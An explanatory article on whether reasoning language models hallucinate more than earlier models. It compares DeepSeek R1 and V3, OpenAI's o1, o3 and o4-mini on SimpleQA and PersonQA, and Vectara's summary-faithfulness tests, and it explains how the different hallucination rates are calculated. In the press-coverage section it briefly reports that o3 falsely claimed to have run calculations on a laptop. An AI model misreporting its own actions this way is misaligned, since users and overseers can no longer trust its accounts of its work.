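# Do reasoning models hallucinate more than the models before them?

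## What is being compared, and how a hallucination rate is worked out

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false, or one that its source document does not support. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Reasoning models do far better than earlier models at competition mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether they also make fewer false statements. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from two reports that seem to conflict. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that reasoning training helped its R1 model answer more factual questions correctly, while OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than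 o1. These findings can both be true because the two companies compared different kinds of models and counted different things.

### Two senses of hallucination

A test of summaries will count a true sentence as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it. Suppose a model summarizes a magazine article about antibiotics and writes, "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." If the article never mentions Fleming, that sentence is true but unfaithful to its source. If the article does mention him but misprints the year as 1938, a summary that repeats the error is faithful to the article even though the date is false.

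In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) call the two properties factuality and source faithfulness. Their definition of hallucination covers failures of both, because it includes any content unsupported by the task's frame of reference, which may be the world or a single document. They caution that when a factuality check searches the open web and finds no source for a claim, the claim is unknown rather than false.

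The two properties can move in opposite directions. A model with wide knowledge has more true facts to add to a summary that aren't in the source, so it could do well on a quiz and badly on a summarization test. The rest of this section mostly concerns closed-book quizzes, where the model has no documents or search and must answer from what it learned in training.

### How a model gets reasoning training

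DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the most natural pair of models for researchers in this area to compare. Both were built from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over 14.8 trillion tokens of text. V3, the ordinary chat model, was released in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model, followed in January 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account of R1 the clearest documentation of a recipe for a reasoning model.

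Developers have two ways to turn a starting model into a reasoning model. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model to imitate worked examples of written reasoning by adjusting its parameters so that it is more likely to produce similar text. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts at a problem and training makes attempts like those that earned a reward more likely.

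*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details of the second. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. On a mathematics problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (A separate reward covers the format of the output.) The algorithm then rates each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

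If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training. The content of the chain of thought gets no separate reward. An answer of "I don't know" would match no reference answer, so it would get 0, the same as a wrong answer.

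The questions with automatically checkable answers came from mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science and logic. Most are problems to work out rather than obscure facts to remember, so the effect on factual recall was hard to predict.

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no imitation stage. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. Its reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself DeepSeek used a longer sequence:

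1. It trained V3-Base to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, made by filtering and rewriting R1-Zero's output. Developers call this step a "cold start".
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable questions.
3. It had the model from step 2 solve a large number of problems, kept about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other work such as writing, translation and factual questions, and trained on the whole collection by imitation.
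4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning. In the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, this round also used reward models, which score how helpful and harmless an answer is.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that step 3 started again from V3-Base. The model from step 2 therefore contributed to R1 only through the text it generated.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by training open Qwen and Llama models to imitate the 800,000 examples from step 3, without reinforcement learning. Here, distillation means training a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one.

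These releases illustrate the three recipes that Yao and colleagues use to sort reasoning models:

- **Both stages**: imitation of written reasoning, then reinforcement learning. R1 is the example.
- **Reinforcement learning only**: R1-Zero, and several later models from other groups.
- **Distillation only**: the six small DeepSeek models, and the smaller members of Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

Yu and colleagues point out that the data, the rewards and the optimization method often change together with the recipe, so comparing models by recipe label does not isolate the cause of a difference. The starting models differ too. Two of DeepSeek's six distilled models began as Qwen models specialized in mathematics, and the largest began as a Llama model that already had chat training.

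Even V3 and R1 are an imperfect before-and-after pair, because neither was developed from the other and training material passed between them in both directions. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the mathematics, coding and logic examples in V3's training were generated using an internal version of R1, and V3 also had some reinforcement learning on checkable answers. R1, in turn, reused part of V3's training data for ordinary tasks. V3 can fairly be called a non-reasoning model because it writes no long chain of thought, but reasoning training still influenced it. Comparing the two may therefore understate the effect of reasoning training, whether it increases or reduces hallucination.

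### SimpleQA and TriviaQA

These comparisons often use two sets of questions. One is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer that should not change over time. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The OpenAI team collected the questions adversarially, so the person writing a question could keep it only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, nearly always versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and the team kept it only if the two people agreed.

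Because of that filter, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is a poor guide to its error rate on everyday questions. The filter could also have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but Anthropic's Claude models scored low too, which suggests that the questions are hard in general.

A model judge, here a ChatGPT model with written instructions, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer is usually graded incorrect even if it is hedged, as in "I think it was X, but I'm not sure." But a small change in wording can change the grade. Under the judge's instructions, if the reference answer is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect and "around 100k" is not attempted. The OpenAI team read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on two.

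The reference answers are a bigger source of error. Wei and colleagues had a third person check 1,000 questions, and estimated from this that about 3% have something wrong with them. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found wrong labels, repeated questions and an uneven spread of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions. Chance can also move a score on the original set by a point or so. A one-point gap between two models on SimpleQA is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

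TriviaQA is older and easier than SimpleQA. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered about 95,000 question-and-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and attached documents to them to test reading. Hallucination researchers remove the documents and use the questions as a closed-book quiz. Yao and colleagues did this with 17,944 of the questions, and used a model judge in place of the original grading, which required an exact match of wording. Exact matching would have marked "Brunei" wrong as the country that the Malaysian town of Limbang splits in two, because the reference answer is "Abode of Peace", a name for Brunei. In their tests, V3 got about three quarters of TriviaQA right and about a quarter of SimpleQA.

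### Accuracy and three rates with one name

With three grades, a model's results on a quiz come down to three counts: right, wrong and declined. Declining to answer, for example with "I don't know", is abstention. Accuracy is right answers divided by all questions. For falsehoods there are three different fractions, and people call each of them the "hallucination rate":

- **Wrong-answer rate**: wrong answers divided by all questions.
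- **Error rate among attempts**: wrong answers divided by the questions the model tried to answer (right plus wrong).
- **Guess rate**: wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right (wrong plus declined).

Take two invented models and 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Declined | 45 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% |
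| Wrong-answer rate | 15% | 30% |
| Error rate among attempts | 27% | 33% |
| Guess rate | 25% | 75% |

Model B knows more than model A but also states more falsehoods. Depending on the fraction used, it hallucinates slightly more than A, twice as much, or three times as much. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The wrong-answer rate is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. The error rate among attempts is the share of its answers that are wrong. The guess rate is how often the model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't give the right answer. This rate can be high even for a model that is seldom wrong. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong and none declined has a guess rate of 100%.

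Whether B is the better model depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of *p* points for a wrong one. Model A then scores 40 − 15*p* and model B scores 60 − 30*p*, so B is ahead when *p* is below 1⅓ and A is ahead when it is above. The F-score, their main single-number summary of SimpleQA, is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are right. It gives A about 52 and B about 63, so a leaderboard ranked by F-score would put B first even though it gives twice as many wrong answers.

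With real models, the choice of rate can change which one appears to hallucinate more. In the original SimpleQA results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model without reasoning training, got 28.9% of the questions right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the other 35.0%. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 42.7% right and 48.1% wrong, and declined 9.2%. o1-preview hallucinated more by the wrong-answer rate (48% against 36%) and the guess rate (84% against 51%), but slightly less by the error rate among attempts (53% against 56%). The models come from different companies, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

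It is not always obvious what a published hallucination rate is a share of. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents a closed-book test of 6,000 questions and reports the guess rate as its "hallucination rate". OpenAI's GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, has an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. These add up to 120%, so they cannot both be shares of all questions. The 81% is a share of the 61% of questions that GPT-5 did not get right, so it answered about 49% of the whole test wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, with an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, answered about 22% of the whole test wrongly. GPT-5's hallucination rate is about three times Haiku's, but their error rates on the questions they attempted are similar, at about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku.

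The wording of a test's prompt can also affect the results, because two of the three rates depend directly on how often a model declines to answer. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces the AA-Omniscience prompt, which includes an instruction that admitting to not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. Without that instruction, the same model might guess more often.

Some reports give only accuracy. For SimpleQA, *DeepSeek-R1* gives only the share of questions that each model got right, which was 30.1% for R1. The other 69.9% could be mostly wrong answers or mostly abstentions. A rise in accuracy alone does not show that a model states fewer falsehoods, as models A and B illustrate.

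### What reasoning models are compared with

The question "do reasoning models hallucinate more?" also leaves open what the comparison is with, and researchers have filled the gap in four ways.

The most direct comparison is between a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart, meaning the model it was built from or the nearest released model without reasoning training. R1 and V3 are such a pair. The choice of counterpart can change the size of the result a lot. R1's 30.1% on SimpleQA is 5 points above V3's 24.9%, but 10 points above the 20.1% of V3-Base, the model R1 started from. Yao and colleagues used V3 because V3-Base is very expensive to run and no company offered it as an online service.

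When a newer reasoning model is compared with an older one, such as o3 with o1, the presence of reasoning training cannot explain a rise in falsehoods, because both models had it. The newer model might have had more of it, but other parts of the training may have changed too, and companies seldom publish enough to tell.

Some models, such as Qwen3-32B, let the user turn thinking on or off. Yao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's two modes. Both use the same parameters, which removes most of the usual differences between models. The comparison measures the effect of writing out a chain of thought before the answer, but it cannot measure the effect of training, because the training is the same in both modes.

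The last comparison leaves thinking turned on and varies the amount, through a reasoning effort setting or a token limit. It can show how a longer chain of thought affects the answers of a model that already reasons, but not how that model would have answered if its developers had never trained it to reason.

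## OpenAI's own figures for o1, o3 and o4-mini

On April 16, 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, along with a system card, the safety testing report it issues with a major model. OpenAI (2025) reported in the card that, on a test of questions about people, o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier o1. Newspapers and technology sites took this as a sign that reasoning models were becoming less truthful.

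But o1 is also a reasoning model, so this comparison doesn't show how reasoning models differ from models without reasoning training. OpenAI had run the same tests on models without that training, such as GPT-4o, and published the results in several other documents. Compared with those models, o3 and o4-mini look much less unusual.

### PersonQA and the April 2025 results

OpenAI built the test about people, PersonQA, for internal use. It describes the test as a set of questions and publicly available facts intended to elicit hallucinations. The facts fall into 18 categories, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The cards do not give the questions, their number, or how OpenAI chose the people, so nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

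One known flaw in PersonQA is that its answer key can go out of date, because facts about living people change. In February 2025 OpenAI ran it on deep research, a web-searching tool powered by an early version of o3. The tool got 86% of the questions right and hallucinated on 13%, but some of the answers counted as hallucinations were correct and the key was out of date. For example, the tool might correctly list more of a well-known person's children than the key did. The same flaw would count against any model with training data newer than the key. OpenAI does not say how many questions it affects.

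The April card also has results for SimpleQA. These are the figures in full:

| Test | Measure | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

On both tests, o3 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than o1. o4-mini gave fewer right answers than o1 and more wrong ones.

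The card's hallucination section does not mention whether the models could search the web, but they probably could not. OpenAI ran both tests without browsing for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025), and o4-mini's SimpleQA results there are close to the April ones. The error rate of o3 with web search is therefore likely to be different, and the deep research result suggests it is much lower.

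### The other two rates

OpenAI doesn't make clear what these figures are shares of. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". If the accuracy and hallucination rates were both shares of attempts, they would add up to 1 for every model. They do for o3 on SimpleQA, but o1's add up to 0.91 on SimpleQA and 0.63 on PersonQA.

Accuracy and hallucination rate are most naturally read as shares of all questions. On this reading, the hallucination rate is the share the model answered wrongly, and the remaining questions are those it declined to answer. That would mean o4-mini declined 1% of SimpleQA questions, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* later gave the same figure for the model's abstention rate.

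If every answer that was neither right nor hallucinated was an abstention, the other two rates are as follows. They could be off by about a percentage point because OpenAI rounded the original figures.

| Test | Model | Declined | Error rate among attempts | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o3 | 0% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 1% | 80% | 99% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 9% | 48% | 83% |
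| PersonQA | o3 | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 37% | 25% | 30% |

On PersonQA, o3's published hallucination rate is 2.1 times o1's, its error rate among attempted answers is 1.4 times o1's, and its guess rate is 2.7 times o1's. On SimpleQA, the two models' error rates among attempted answers differ by only about 3 percentage points.

By a rough calculation, the fact that o3 answered more questions than o1 accounts for about 4 of the 7 points between them on SimpleQA and about 7 of the 17 points on PersonQA. On SimpleQA, o1 answered 91% of the questions and got 48% of those wrong, which is 44% of the whole test. If it had answered every question, as o3 did, and kept the same error rate, it would have got 48% of the test wrong. On PersonQA, o1 answered 63% of the questions and got 16% of the whole test wrong. If it had answered 92%, as o3 did,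 and kept the same error rate, it would have got 23% of the test wrong.

It probably explains more than that, because the calculation assumes that o1 would have done as well on the questions it declined as on the ones it answered. A model that declines sensibly will decline the questions it is least likely to get right. For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Those totals would result if o3 knew as much as o1 but guessed at 29 questions that o1 had declined, and got 12 of them right. They would also result if o3 got some questions wrong that o1 had got right, and did better on others. Question-by-question results could distinguish these two cases, but OpenAI did not publish any.

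Whether o3 is better than o1 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggested a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts a penalty for a wrong one. Under that rule, o3 beats o1 on PersonQA only if the penalty is below about 0.7 points, and on SimpleQA only if it is below about 0.3. If the penalty is one point, o1 scores higher on both tests.

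### Comparison with models that had no reasoning training

GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chat model when o1 appeared, and GPT-4o mini was its small version. Neither is a reasoning model. The table below compares the reasoning models with these two and with GPT-4.5, a third non-reasoning model, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

The SimpleQA figures for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini come from Wei and colleagues, and those for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). The PersonQA figures for GPT-4o and o1 come from the deep research card, those for the three older small models from the o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), and the one for GPT-4.5 from its own card (OpenAI, 2025). All figures are percentages, and "error rate" means the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

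| Model | Reasoning training | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA error rate | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 38 | 61 | 61 | 50 | 30 | 38 |
| o1 (February 2025) | Yes | 47 | 44 | 48 | 55 | 20 | 27 |
| o3 | Yes | 49 | 51 | 51 | 59 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 63 | 37 | 37 | 78 | 19 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 9 | 91 | 91 | 28 | 52 | 65 |
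| o1-mini | Yes | 8 | 63 | 89 | 20 | 27 | 58 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 15 | 80 | 84 | 22 | 15 | 41 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 20 | 79 | 80 | 36 | 48 | 57 |

The GPT-4o entry needs explaining because OpenAI has published conflicting PersonQA results for that model. The GPT-4.5 card lists 28% accuracy and a 52% hallucination rate, while the deep research card lists 50% and 30%. The 28% figure is almost certainly a labeling mistake, since it matches GPT-4o mini's accuracy in the o3-mini card. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* quotes a 30% hallucination rate for GPT-4o from the GPT-4.5 card, so OpenAI seems to have corrected at least one version. At 52%, GPT-4o would be far worse than o3, but at 30% it is slightly better.

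The reasoning model o1 hallucinated less than its predecessor GPT-4o on both SimpleQA and PersonQA by all three rates, and it also got more questions right. Among the small models, o1-mini gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o mini, by 27 points on SimpleQA and 25 on PersonQA, mostly because it declined to answer far more often. Declining more often also lost it some right answers, about 9 points on PersonQA.

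OpenAI noticed the extra caution at the time, and its *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that reasoning models might use their thinking to recognize when they don't know an answer. Wei and colleagues found some supporting evidence. They put each question to a model 100 times and compared how often it gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the early release of o1, the two rates roughly matched, more closely than for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or o1-mini. Such a model has the information it needs to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

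The April 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, don't fit this explanation well. On SimpleQA, o3 declined almost no questions and o4-mini declined 1%, about the same as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, at 1% each. So not every model with reasoning training declines hard questions the way o1 did.

Even so, o3 and o4-mini compare fairly well with the older chat models. On SimpleQA, o3's share of wrong answers was 10 points lower than GPT-4o's. On PersonQA it was 3 points higher (33% against 30%), but o3's error rate among attempts was slightly lower. o4-mini had a lower share of wrong answers and a lower error rate among attempts than GPT-4o mini on both tests. o3's 33% is the only falsehood figure in the table that is higher for either April model than for the GPT-4o model of its size class.

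That 3-point difference may be due to chance. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, a test would need about 1,800 questions or more to distinguish a gap of this size from chance, and the length of PersonQA is unknown. The 17-point gap between o3 and o1 would be hard to attribute to chance even with 200 questions.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also imperfect. The SimpleQA team filtered its questions mainly against versions of GPT-4, so the test may be harder on GPT-4o than on o1 or o3. OpenAI also doesn't name the model it started from in its account of how it trained o3. GPT-4o is the nearest well-documented chat model, but o3 may have started from a better one, in which case the benefit of reasoning training would be smaller than it looks, or even negative.

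GPT-4.5 shows how much a model's size and pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, could matter. It writes no chain of thought before answering, yet its wrong-answer rate was 14 points lower than o3's on both tests. It also answered 78% of PersonQA questions correctly, against 59% for o3. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest chat model yet and credited the reduction in hallucinations to more pretraining. Comparing only GPT-4.5 and o3 could suggest that reasoning training makes models hallucinate more, while comparing GPT-4o and o1 could suggest the opposite. Neither pair keeps the size and pretraining of the models fixed.

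GPT-4.5 made fewer false statements than o3 because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined more often. It declined about 3% of PersonQA questions and less than 1% of SimpleQA questions.

### OpenAI's explanations

In the April card, OpenAI explained o3's results by saying that the model "tends to make more claims overall", which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. It added that the effect appeared minor on SimpleQA and larger on PersonQA.

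The figures match this description, since o3 answered more questions than o1 and gave more right and more wrong answers on both tests. The description doesn't explain why o3 answered more often, and OpenAI said that finding the cause would take more research.

The two models differed in more than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI presents o3 and o4-mini as models that search the web and run code while they reason. A model that usually looks things up might have been trained less to say when it doesn't know, which would show in a test without browsing. This is only a guess, and OpenAI published no test of it.

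OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, writing that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The SimpleQA results fit this explanation well. Every small model in the table got at least 63% of the questions wrong, while the large models got at most 61% wrong.

The limited-knowledge explanation does not fit the PersonQA results for o3-mini well. OpenAI released that model less than three months before o4-mini. o3-mini answered only 22% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for o4-mini, but it hallucinated on only 15%, compared with 48%, because it declined to answer nearly two thirds of them. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it can decline or make something up, and o3-mini mostly declined.

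On SimpleQA, however, o3-mini declined only about 5% of the questions and got 80% wrong. o1 shows a similar pattern in the April figures. It got 47% right on both tests, but declined 37% of the questions on PersonQA and only 9% on SimpleQA. Something about questions on people seems to have made these models decline more often. One possible cause is privacy training. OpenAI has long taught its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals, and a model that overdid this would decline some harmless questions about public figures. If so, part of the rise in hallucination on PersonQA could reflect a change in how OpenAI's models treat questions about people, and would be weak evidence about their honesty on other subjects. This explanation is also a guess, because OpenAI's cards don't separate refusals from admissions of ignorance.

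### Retests of the same model

The size of the increase from o1 to o3 also depends on which o1 result is used. OpenAI notes in the April card that it tested the latest versions of models already in service, such as o1, so their results may differ slightly from those at launch.

The difference was larger on PersonQA. o1 answered 55% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly in February 2025, compared with 47% and 16% in April. Its error rate on the questions it attempted barely changed, from 27% to 25%, while the share it declined to answer rose from 25% to 37%. Either OpenAI had updated o1 in a way that made it more cautious, or the test or its grading had changed. o1's SimpleQA figures were the same in both months.

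Compared with the April result for o1, o3 hallucinated about twice as often, and compared with the February result, 1.65 times as often. The February result also fits less well with OpenAI's account that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, because o3 gave only 4 percentage points more right answers than o1 but 13 points more wrong ones.

o4-mini changed even more. When OpenAI tested it again for the August card, its hallucination rate on PersonQA had dropped from 48% to 36% with no change in accuracy. A 12-point move under one model name, in under four months, is a reason for care with any single PersonQA figure.

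### How the press read the figures

Techzine credited TechCrunch with the first report on the PersonQA results, and many others followed. Futurism called o4-mini's 48% hallucination rate "abysmal". It also cited tests by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, in which o3 claimed to have done calculations on a MacBook Pro outside the chat. Neither PersonQA nor SimpleQA measures false claims like this about a model's own actions.

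TechSpot described the results as the reversal of a trend, and wrote that o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than earlier reasoning models and more than GPT-4o. The claim about earlier reasoning models is right for PersonQA, but on SimpleQA o3 gave fewer wrong answers than o1-mini or o3-mini. The claim about GPT-4o holds for o3 only on PersonQA, by those uncertain 3 points. It holds for o4-mini on both tests, but o4-mini is a small model and GPT-4o is a large one, and o4-mini did better than GPT-4o mini.

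The broadest claim appeared in a May 2025 New York Times article, which also ran in The Star as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). It reported that reasoning systems from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were "generating more errors, not fewer", and that on one test newer systems hallucinated at rates "as high as 79%".

The 79% is o4-mini's result on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard questions. The figure is accurate, but it is weak evidence that models have got worse, because the article compared o4-mini, a small model, with o1, a large one that scored 44%. GPT-4o mini, a small model from before OpenAI's reasoning models, got 90.5% of the same questions wrong.

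In the article, Laura Perez-Beltrachini, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, suggested that hallucinations may increase because systems trained this way focus on one task and start to forget others. OpenAI's figures don't show such forgetting between o1 and o3, since o3 got more questions right on both tests. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told the newspaper that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini. The results for GPT-4o and o1, which the article did not include, support the first claim.

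In June, Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2 and a fellow at Harvard Business School, disputed the earlier article in an interview for Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025). Sanders accepted that o3 hallucinates more, but said this was because reasoning models guess repeatedly until they reach a satisfactory answer, and so take "more swings at the plate". o3 did answer more questions than o1. But if reasoning itself made models answer more questions, o1 should have answered more than GPT-4o, and it answered fewer on both tests.

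The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had already questioned the coverage in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a post of April 21, 2025. He found the rise from 16% to 33% interesting, but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines when OpenAI had shared so little about PersonQA. The version of the card he quoted had no SimpleQA results, so OpenAI seems to have added them later. Those results partly address his objection, because SimpleQA is public and o3 did worse than o1 on it too, although by 7 points instead of 17.

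## Summaries checked against their source text

SimpleQA and PersonQA test what a model remembers. When a company uses a model to summarize reports or answer questions from its own files, faithfulness to those files matters more. The best-known test of this comes from Vectara, which sells software that searches a company's documents and writes answers from them. In early 2025, Vectara reported hallucinations in 14.3% of DeepSeek-R1's summaries, compared with 3.9% of DeepSeek-V3's. People who read a sample of the summaries found that most of what R1 had added was true.

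### How the first leaderboard worked

Since 2023, Vectara has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, describe the first version of the ranking in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). For that version, models summarized short articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN, Wikipedia and the Daily Mail. The median length was about 217 words, and a quarter of the articles had 42 words or fewer.

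Vectara gave each model 1,000 of these documents and told it to summarize each one concisely, using only the document's text. A small classifier called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then compared each summary with its source. HHEM gives a score from 0, for a summary the source doesn't support, to 1, for one it fully supports. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and publishes the percentage of such summaries as the model's hallucination rate.

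This rate counts whole summaries rather than sentences or facts, so a single unsupported word can be enough to mark a summary as hallucinated. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* calculates the rates only on the 831 documents that every model agreed to summarize, so refusals don't count against a model. It reports how often each model complied as a separate "answer rate." R1 and V3 both had answer rates of 100%, so refusals don't explain the gap between them.

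Vectara has a commercial interest in the results because it sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations. Both look more useful if hallucination is common and other methods miss it. But Vectara published the summaries from the first leaderboard, so outsiders can check them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

In *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, Vectara also graded the summaries with a method from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which uses general-purpose language models as judges. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Vectara reported a result for each pair of judges. It then graded summaries by OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o in the same way. All figures are percentages of summaries.

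| Judge | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude and Gemini | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

R1 did worse than V3 with every judge Vectara used, but the size of the gap varied widely. R1's hallucination rate was nearly four times V3's according to HHEM and about one and a half times according to the Google method. On roughly 1,000 documents, the smaller gap is 11 to 14 summaries, which could be due to chance if the two sets of summaries are treated as independent samples. The three pairs also share judges, so they are not three separate confirmations. The cross-check gives some support to Vectara's finding that R1 hallucinates more than V3, but it doesn't support the size of the gap Vectara reported.

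The reasoning model o1 was slightly less faithful than GPT-4o according to HHEM, but slightly more faithful according to all three pairs of Google judges. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

HHEM's scores also suggest that R1's problem was confined to a minority of its summaries. The two models had almost the same median score, 0.91 for R1 and 0.93 for V3, but R1's mean was much lower, at 0.82 against 0.92.

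### True facts missing from the source

Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, examined what R1 had added. One source text said only that Weekly Idol "is hosted by comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and rapper Defconn". R1 called it a South Korean television show, which is true but not in the text. R1 also added that the film Rio is animated, and that a passage about case numbers in around 150 countries on March 14 referred to COVID-19. Vectara called this "overhelping", meaning that R1 adds seemingly useful background even though the prompt tells it to stick to the passage.

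Researchers call such additions benign hallucinations, meaning the source doesn't support them but general knowledge does, and a reader would probably accept them. To see how common they were, Vectara randomly chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then read both summaries of each article.

| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
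| R1 (50 summaries) | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| V3 (50 summaries) | 19 | 7 | 12 |

72% of R1's confirmed hallucinations were benign, compared with 37% of V3's. Vectara warns that the way it chose the sample may have inflated R1's share.

The two models had almost the same number of non-benign hallucinations, 13 and 12, which greatly weakens the claim that R1 is less truthful than V3. R1 was less faithful to the text because it often ignored an instruction to use only that text, but in this sample it was hardly more likely to mislead a reader about the world. A sample of 50 can't rule out a moderate difference, and it leaves out every article on which HHEM gave both models the same verdict.

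Even a true detail in a summary can mislead if it isn't in the source text. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract says, and can't tell from the summary which details came from the model's memory. But Vectara's rate is a poor measure of how truthful models are overall. The company describes its leaderboard as "a good analogue" for this, and the R1 results are evidence against that claim.

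Vectara also tested whether R1's chain of thought caused its hallucinations. It gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and asked V3 to write the summary. V3's hallucination rate was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. When Vectara instead added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, the rate fell to 1.5%. The company concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause and that something in R1's training might be.

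The first half of that conclusion holds for the reasoning text, since V3 did not add more unsupported facts when given R1's notes. But V3 never went through R1's training, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning training made R1 tend to add background.

### How often automatic judges agree with people

The human readings help explain why HHEM and the Google judges disagreed so much about R1. HHEM agreed with the human readers on 88% of R1's summaries. A language model asked only whether a summary contained hallucinations agreed with them on 14%, and one using Google's prompt agreed on 17%. Since people had marked 46 of the 50 summaries as hallucinated, a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 8%. The language models were approving nearly all the true additions. Telling the judge to go through the summary sentence by sentence raised its agreement to 78%.

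HHEM did less well on V3's summaries, where its verdicts matched people's 70% of the time. The published figures imply that it missed the hallucination in at least 12 of the 19 V3 summaries where people found one. If the 50 articles are typical of all those where HHEM gave the two models' summaries different verdicts, counting the missed hallucinations would roughly double V3's rate of 3.9%. R1's rate would then be about twice V3's instead of nearly four times.

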